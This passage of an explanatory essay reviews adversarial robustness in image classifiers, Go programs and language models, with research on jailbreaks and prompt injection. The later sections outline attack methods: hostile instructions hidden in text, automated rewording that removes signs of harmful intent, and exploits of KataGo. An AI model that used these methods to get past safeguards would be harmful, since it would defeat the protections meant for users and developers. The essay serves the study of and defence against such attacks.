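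*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to make the perturbations. Davis, reviewing the evidence on squiggles, was most impressed by this result. The group trained networks to resist changes of L2 length up to 3, then used them to design changes of length up to 30 to photographs with 150,528 pixel values. A change of length 30 alters each value by about 20 levels out of 255 on average, so people can usually see it. But it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and the group estimated that people's answers are stable under random changes of this size.

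People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At a length of 30:

- Perturbations designed to make a robust network abandon the correct answer had the same effect on people about 90 per cent of the time.
- Perturbations aimed at a particular animal led people to choose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.
- Perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.
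- Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, didn't work either.

Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the correct answer. People were still harder to fool than the networks. Fooling a person typically took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling a separately trained robust network.

Robust networks, unlike ordinary ones, therefore share some of people's sensitivity to small changes in a photograph, such as those that turn a dog into a bird. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses brain scans of people looking at photographs and reports a similar contrast between models of brain activity built on robust and ordinary networks.

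Gaziv's group also started from random noise, and people then chose the target animal 70 per cent of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict Salvatore's finding that samples grown from noise mostly look like noise, because the experiments differed. Gaziv's search used its whole budget, while Salvatore's stopped at a confidence threshold. Gaziv's participants also had to pick one of nine animals even if they saw none, and for some animals the images were often unconvincing. Finally, Gaziv's main networks were trained to resist L2 changes, and the group found that networks trained against L-infinity changes, as Salvatore's were, were less effective at steering people's choices.

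Researchers have disagreed before about results from forced-choice experiments. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give to a strange image, even one resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for which images and answer options were used, agreement fell to near chance. This objection is weaker against Gaziv's results with photographs, because the original animal was among the nine options and people still chose a different one.

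### Images on which robust networks disagree

Gaziv's method finds image changes that affect a network's classification and checks whether they affect people's. Agreement on those changes doesn't show that the boundary between two classes is in the same place for networks and people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images that robust networks classify differently from one another.

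Researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with robust accuracies between 42 and 62 per cent against perturbations of up to 4/255. For each pair, they searched for images that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes and not just static. Sixty people then judged 1,008 of these images, choosing between the two classes with no time limit.

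An individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants at least 85 per cent of the time. Each classifier, tested on the images designed around it, matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The classifiers matched people no more often on images where all ten judges agreed, or when people said they were certain.

The average had to be near 50 per cent, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one of them. One classifier could still have matched people far better than the others. When the group simulated people whose judgements followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored between 85 and 88 per cent. So the result with real people means that none of the four classifiers stood out as closer to people.

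Tests on 17 other robust classifiers avoid this problem, because the group hadn't used them to make or choose the images. These classifiers matched individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2 per cent. More robust classifiers didn't match people more often than less robust ones, although 17 is too few to rule out a modest relationship. The group chose the images to be hard for robust networks, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

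How closely a network matches people can also vary between its layers. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that changed as much as possible while keeping a network's response to a class nearly constant, and asked 25 people to classify them. When the search maximised changes to the pixels, people recognised a robust network's images more easily than an ordinary network's. When it maximised changes to the signals in a deep layer instead, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier, so the robust network lost much of its advantage. Adversarial training seems to have brought the network closer to people in how it treats pixels, but not more abstract properties such as texture and pose.

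*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes similarly mixed results in earlier work, where robust networks still made different errors from people.

### How networks can agree with people near photographs and disagree elsewhere

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training images. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit on perturbations defines a small box around each image. The boxes around all 50,000 training images fill at most 10^−3,689 of the space of possible images. With 300 million generated images, the share would still be no more than about 10^−3,685. The training loss doesn't measure the network's answers outside these boxes, so they depend on how it generalises.

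The earlier example of data on a line shows how both findings can be true. Suppose people, like the labels, classify points by the sign of x1 within 1 unit of the line, but recognise nothing further away. A robust network with k = 0 computes x1 everywhere. Near the line, any change that flips the network's answer also flips people's, so perturbations designed with the network work on people. But the network is as confident at (3, 50) as at (3, 0), even though people recognise nothing at (3, 50) or anywhere else more than 1 unit from the line, which is almost all of the plane.

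An ordinary image classifier can't report that an image contains none of the classes it knows, because its probabilities have to add up to 1 across those classes. It can spread them evenly, but ordinary and adversarial training rarely encourage this. This would explain confident labels for noise, but not the disagreements in Reznik and colleagues' experiment, where people did see one of the two classes. In those cases, the networks' boundary between the classes was in a different place from people's. The group suggests that generative classifiers might do better, because modelling the images of each class also constrains the classifier's answers for images far from the training data. Earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave this idea some support, but nobody has yet tested it at the scale of ImageNet with images like those in the experiment.

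### Is there one true labelling?

The usual assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change an image's correct label presupposes that the image has one. The human experiments show that the correct label isn't always well defined, since people's answers can depend on how long they look and which options they have. People also disagree with one another, and in Reznik's experiment two people gave different answers to the same image nearly a fifth of the time.

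People rarely change their answers when an ordinary photograph is perturbed by the usual amount, so a network that calls a slightly speckled panda a gibbon is wrong by any reasonable standard. The exceptions include some attacked CIFAR-10 images in Bartoldson's human trial, which people no longer gave their original labels.

Larger perturbations are harder to judge. Suppose a change of length 30 makes most people call a photograph of a dog a bird, and a robust network also classifies it as a bird. If the correct label is what people see, this network is right and one that still classifies the image as a dog is wrong. If the correct label is that of the original photograph, both the robust network and the people are wrong. A network can't satisfy both standards, so a low score on perturbations this large may not be a fault in the network.

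Elsayed and colleagues had to decide what would count as fooling a person. If an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a model differs from people, nobody could make one for people. They therefore treated the label people gave the clean image as the truth, and kept the perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time would still give that label. They acknowledged that judging whether people with unlimited time had been fooled would require a better source of truth than human labels. The original scene can't always provide one, because a heavily altered photograph no longer shows any real scene.

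A more realistic target for a classifier would be the share of people who choose each answer, including "none of these", under stated viewing conditions. This would nearly always be a single label for images close to photographs. For an image halfway between a dog and a bird, it would be a mixture of labels, so a network that confidently chose either animal would be wrong. A network that matched people perfectly would also copy their errors, which may be undesirable when the correct answer doesn't depend on what people see. Elsayed's group gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime.

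## Go programs and language models: vulnerability at the largest scale of training

The rules of the board game Go determine who wins, so whether a program's move is a mistake doesn't depend on human perception. A program can also generate new training data by playing against itself for as long as its makers pay for the computing. If enough data and a good enough fit removed the vulnerability, Go programs should be among the first systems without it.

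*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

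The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang's group trained an attacking network by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first opponent they trained used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The group blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new opponent, using 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. That opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Even at 10 million visits,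 which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo without the patch lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The new opponent is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An expert player on the research team learned the approach from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose. The trained opponent also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs which it had not trained against.

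This resembles the example of data on a line. KataGo fits the games it plays against itself extremely well, but those games probably contain few large rings, so the training loss hardly depends on how the network evaluates them. Unlike in that example, the rules of Go give every such position a correct value, and KataGo's value is wrong.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions typical of the attack to start 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang's group trained the opponent further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

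*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others, after KataGo had trained with this one for longer. One of the others alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. The table shows how newly trained opponents fared.

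| Defence | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91 |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds, opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds, opponent trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

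The opponent in the first row used a new trick that didn't involve rings. All the others still won by capturing a ring, but the ring's size and the stones inside it varied. People hardly notice these variations and can defend against all of them about equally well, but for KataGo they were different enough that learning to handle one did little to help it handle the next.

The transformer had trained only on its own games and played at about the level of top professionals. It lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits even to Wang's original opponent, which had trained against a convolutional network. That rules out convolution as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would seek.

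Training an attacker still took much less compute than training the defended program. The opponent with the new trick used 6 per cent of its victim's training compute, and the separately trained one in the table used less than 5 per cent. But the defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained opponent won only 4 per cent of its games, and more training no longer helped.

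In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. If so, Christiano's forecast about adversarial training would still hold, although nine rounds were far from enough.

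### What counts as an attack on a language model

A language model learns to predict text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. Researchers use the word "robustness" for its resistance to at least three things, which have different connections to fitting:

- A tiny perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. Examples are faint speckle on a photograph, or a few meaningless words at the end of an email that a spam filter has to sort. This is the original problem, and it bears directly on whether better fitting helps.
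- An unusual but legitimate input, such as a Go position with a large ring or a well-known riddle with one detail changed, has a right answer of its own. Failures here also bear on fitting, because they show which inputs the training data left out.
- Some text asks the model to break its rules. A jailbreak is a request worded to obtain something the developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else.

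A model can understand a forbidden request perfectly and still comply. Whether it should comply depends on rules its developer chose, which can't be inferred from any amount of ordinary text. Compliance alone is therefore little evidence about fitting. It becomes relevant when the rule is clear, the model normally follows it, and a change that shouldn't matter makes the model break it.

### Model size and adversarial training

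In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly studied the text equivalent of a tiny perturbation. They took Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion, and trained them to classify text, for example as spam or as a positive film review. The main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each text. They either designed the tasks so that the attack would not change the correct label, or checked a sample of the attacked texts to confirm that it had not.

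Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

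Adversarial training was far more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation, because each example takes more to process. They also generalised better when the attacker put the extra tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

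For each model, Howe's group then plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the compute needed for an attack grows proportionally more slowly than the compute used for defence. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute only forces the attacker to use twice as much.

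Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. This prediction is an extrapolation from fairly small models that classify spam. The slope also leaves out one advantage for the defender, who trains once, while the attacker has to repeat the search for every text.

The evidence on size is no more encouraging for jailbreaks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that larger models take more computation to attack but don't become correspondingly more robust. Training against attacks helps. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacking and a defending model trained together, much as in Tseng's nine rounds. For one Qwen model, the success rate of an attack in readable English fell from 45.0 to 7.2 per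 cent. An attack that uses gradients still succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, down from 61.6.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their makers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how longer reasoning, without any adversarial training, affects the robustness of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini.

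In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when a model had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions.

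Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning gave the language model little protection against an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, so answering the reworded request might not have broken the rules. Similarly, some attacked images in Bartoldson's study no longer showed their original class, so the network was not clearly wrong to classify them differently.

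They also tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. Accuracy improved with more reasoning, but the images had not been designed to fool o1, and accuracy on the unaltered versions also improved.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Models that were already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, gained the most. Less robust models also began to benefit when the attacker's budget was smaller, which kept the altered inputs closer to familiar ones. If this is right, reasoning can't replace a good fit, because it relies on what the network has already recognised.

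The benefit of more reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can see the reasoning steps. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning made models consistently less robust when the attacker could see them. A longer chain has more steps in which forbidden content could appear. If each step independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing such content, a chain of 1,000 steps would reveal some about 63 per cent of the time.

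### Altered images and hostile text in 2026

Twelve years after GoogLeNet labelled a panda "gibbon", *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows three commercial models describing a slightly altered picture of a panda as a dog. The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary web pages. All three also described a picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The changes to the pictures are so faint that the paper magnifies them tenfold to show them.

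These examples show that training on an enormous range of images hadn't removed the original problem. They were selected, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed, and the models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading models at the end of 2026.

An attacker can't compute gradients for a closed model and has to rely on attacks that transfer from open ones. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reports that this takes a lot of computation, because high success rates require hundreds of steps, each of which runs several image-processing networks forwards and backwards. For comparison, Zaremba and colleagues cite an ImageNet classifier with about a billion parameters that processed about 5 billion examples during adversarial training. Its accuracy was 83.9 per cent on clean images and 71 per cent under attack, for perturbations of up to 4/255.

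Resistance to prompt injection has improved much more visibly, although the published tests differ too much to be compared directly. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99 per cent of the time, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.

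Vulnerability also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 per cent, even with extra safeguards.

Claude Opus 5 was released later in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

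Newer models aren't better on every measure. In the system card it published with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated jailbreak against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Sustained automated attacks could still break these heavily tested models.

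The best protection against prompt injection may come from outside the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences with an attacker that keeps rewording its instructions until an attack succeeds. Training a detector on those rewordings would only lead attackers to find new ones, much as in Go. The strongest defences instead restricted the sources from which an agent may take the details of its actions, regardless of any instructions in the text it reads. This restriction works without improving the model's fit, which is another reason to distinguish prompt injection from the panda example.

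### Errors on questions people find easy

Models can make mistakes that look absurd even when nobody is attacking them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants, and sampled six answers to each question.

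The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7 and the weakest model 18.6. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would give a stricter score of only about 70 per cent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions.

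The questions are legitimate inputs, and nobody computed a gradient to find them. They aren't a random sample, because the group kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Calling them easy also needs some qualification, because individual people, working without a calculator, answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. That is below the best models' single-try scores. But people and models struggled with different kinds of question, and human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across the kinds. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures.

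Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision questions. This fits the idea that reasoning can't recover visual information the network failed to extract. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail or a false premise and answered the familiar version of the question.

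Better models make far fewer of these errors, so progress in fitting helps on unusual but legitimate inputs. But like adversarial examples, the remaining errors are often isolated and shared between models. A model that failed one question usually got its close variants right, and different models tended to fail the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers.
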